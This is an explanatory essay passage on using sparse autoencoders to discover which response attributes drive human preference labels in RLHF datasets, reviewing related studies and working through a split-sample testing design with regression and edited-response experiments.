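The case for discovery is strongest when it finds attributes that a researcher would be unlikely to include in a list of hypotheses. On HH-RLHF, for example, responses that avoid mentioning robots, aliens or whether the speaker is human gain 10 points, and responses that mention children gain 8. On Community Alignment, responses that emphasize community or social ties lose 20 points, and those that emphasize technology-based solutions lose 19.

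The usual hypotheses don't cover most of Community Alignment's list. Of its 31 features, only two are mainly about formatting, and none is about length or agreement with the user.

Movva and colleagues don't compare their features with a predictor built from standard attributes that are easy to measure, such as word counts, list markers, hedging phrases and refusals. If such a predictor reached an AUC of 0.66, close to the SAE features' average of 0.672, the unusual features would add little to overall predictions. They could still matter in particular conversations, but a developer short on time might reasonably start with the standard attributes.

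### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods work better once a concept is known. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question. The concept may still be a familiar one, as when a researcher finds that surprise predicts clicks on headlines.

The evidence on known concepts comes mainly from two 2025 studies. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on the internal activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B and another on the features of an SAE trained on such activations. The SAE classifiers did not do better, even when the researchers made the tasks harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes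 or noisy labels.

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts using artificial texts that did or did not contain each one. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and finetuning were also better than an SAE at making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of these results.

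Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by noting that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. A classifier for a known concept works from the original activations, so it can use details that the SAE discards. But somebody has to name the concept first, while an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts.

Errors in SAE features also do less damage in discovery than in detection. If a feature for sustainability misses half the responses that mention sustainability, a detector built on it will miss them too. A researcher who only wants a hypothesis can take the feature's description, have an LLM judge mark every response for it, and test those marks against the preference labels without using the SAE's activations.

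The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for the rule is limited. Rajiv Movva and Emma Pierson worked on both this paper and WIMHF, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The paper sorts existing results into two groups, and no experiment varies only whether the concept was known. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that newer SAE methods have done better on known concepts, especially when cost matters, and that some researchers think the most important problems involve concepts people can already name.

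By this rule, WIMHF sometimes uses its SAE for the wrong task. It uses a feature to discover that LMArena voters penalise refusals, but then uses the same feature's activations to choose which labels to reverse, which only requires detecting a known concept. It also uses an SAE feature to personalise the choice between prose and lists, although a program could identify most lists exactly.

### Discovering first and testing afterwards

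A developer can combine the two approaches by using the SAE to suggest hypotheses, then testing them on fresh data. For example, a developer with a dataset of 20,000 pairs might want to know whether it will teach a chatbot to avoid talking about sustainability.

The developer splits the data into two halves of 10,000 pairs, keeping each annotator's pairs in the same half. They train the SAE on the first half, describe its features and estimate their effects. After reading pairs with strong, moderate and zero activations, they pick four surprising features. They add four standard hypotheses: length, formatting, correctness and agreement with invalid claims. They don't use the second half until all eight definitions are final.

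The SAE's description of the sustainability feature is too vague to test well because it covers both relevant and irrelevant mentions. A better definition might be "recommends an option because it is better for the environment", with a separate label for whether the user asked about the environment. Two people apply the definition to 200 pairs from the first half and revise it where they disagree. They then check that an LLM judge gives similar answers.

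The judge next marks every pair in the second half, with $m = +1$ if the definition fits response A better, $-1$ if it fits B better and 0 otherwise. With $t = 1$ when the user asked about the environment and $h_\Delta$ for the difference in the number of headings and list items, the regression is

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + (\beta + \delta t)\,m + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta + \theta\, h_\Delta\big).$$

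If 13% of pairs differ in sustainability, about 1,300 are informative. Suppose 5% of those, or 65 pairs, come from users who asked about the environment, and the sustainable response wins 70% of them. The standard error is about 6 points, so the win rate is roughly three standard errors above 50% and just passes a correction for eight tests. For the other 1,235 pairs, the standard error is only 1.4 points. The developer could therefore learn that annotators dislike sustainability advice when it is irrelevant but want it when they ask.

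The last step is to edit responses to test what causes the penalty. The developer takes 400 responses that don't mention sustainability and makes two versions of each, one with an added sentence about renting or buying second-hand and the other with a neutral sentence of the same length. New annotators then choose between them. With 400 votes, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a 43% win rate for the sustainability version would be strong evidence that annotators dislike the sentence itself. If the two versions win equally often, the penalty probably came from something else in the original responses that mentioned sustainability, such as the failure to name an outfit, and the developer can test that next with the same kind of edit.
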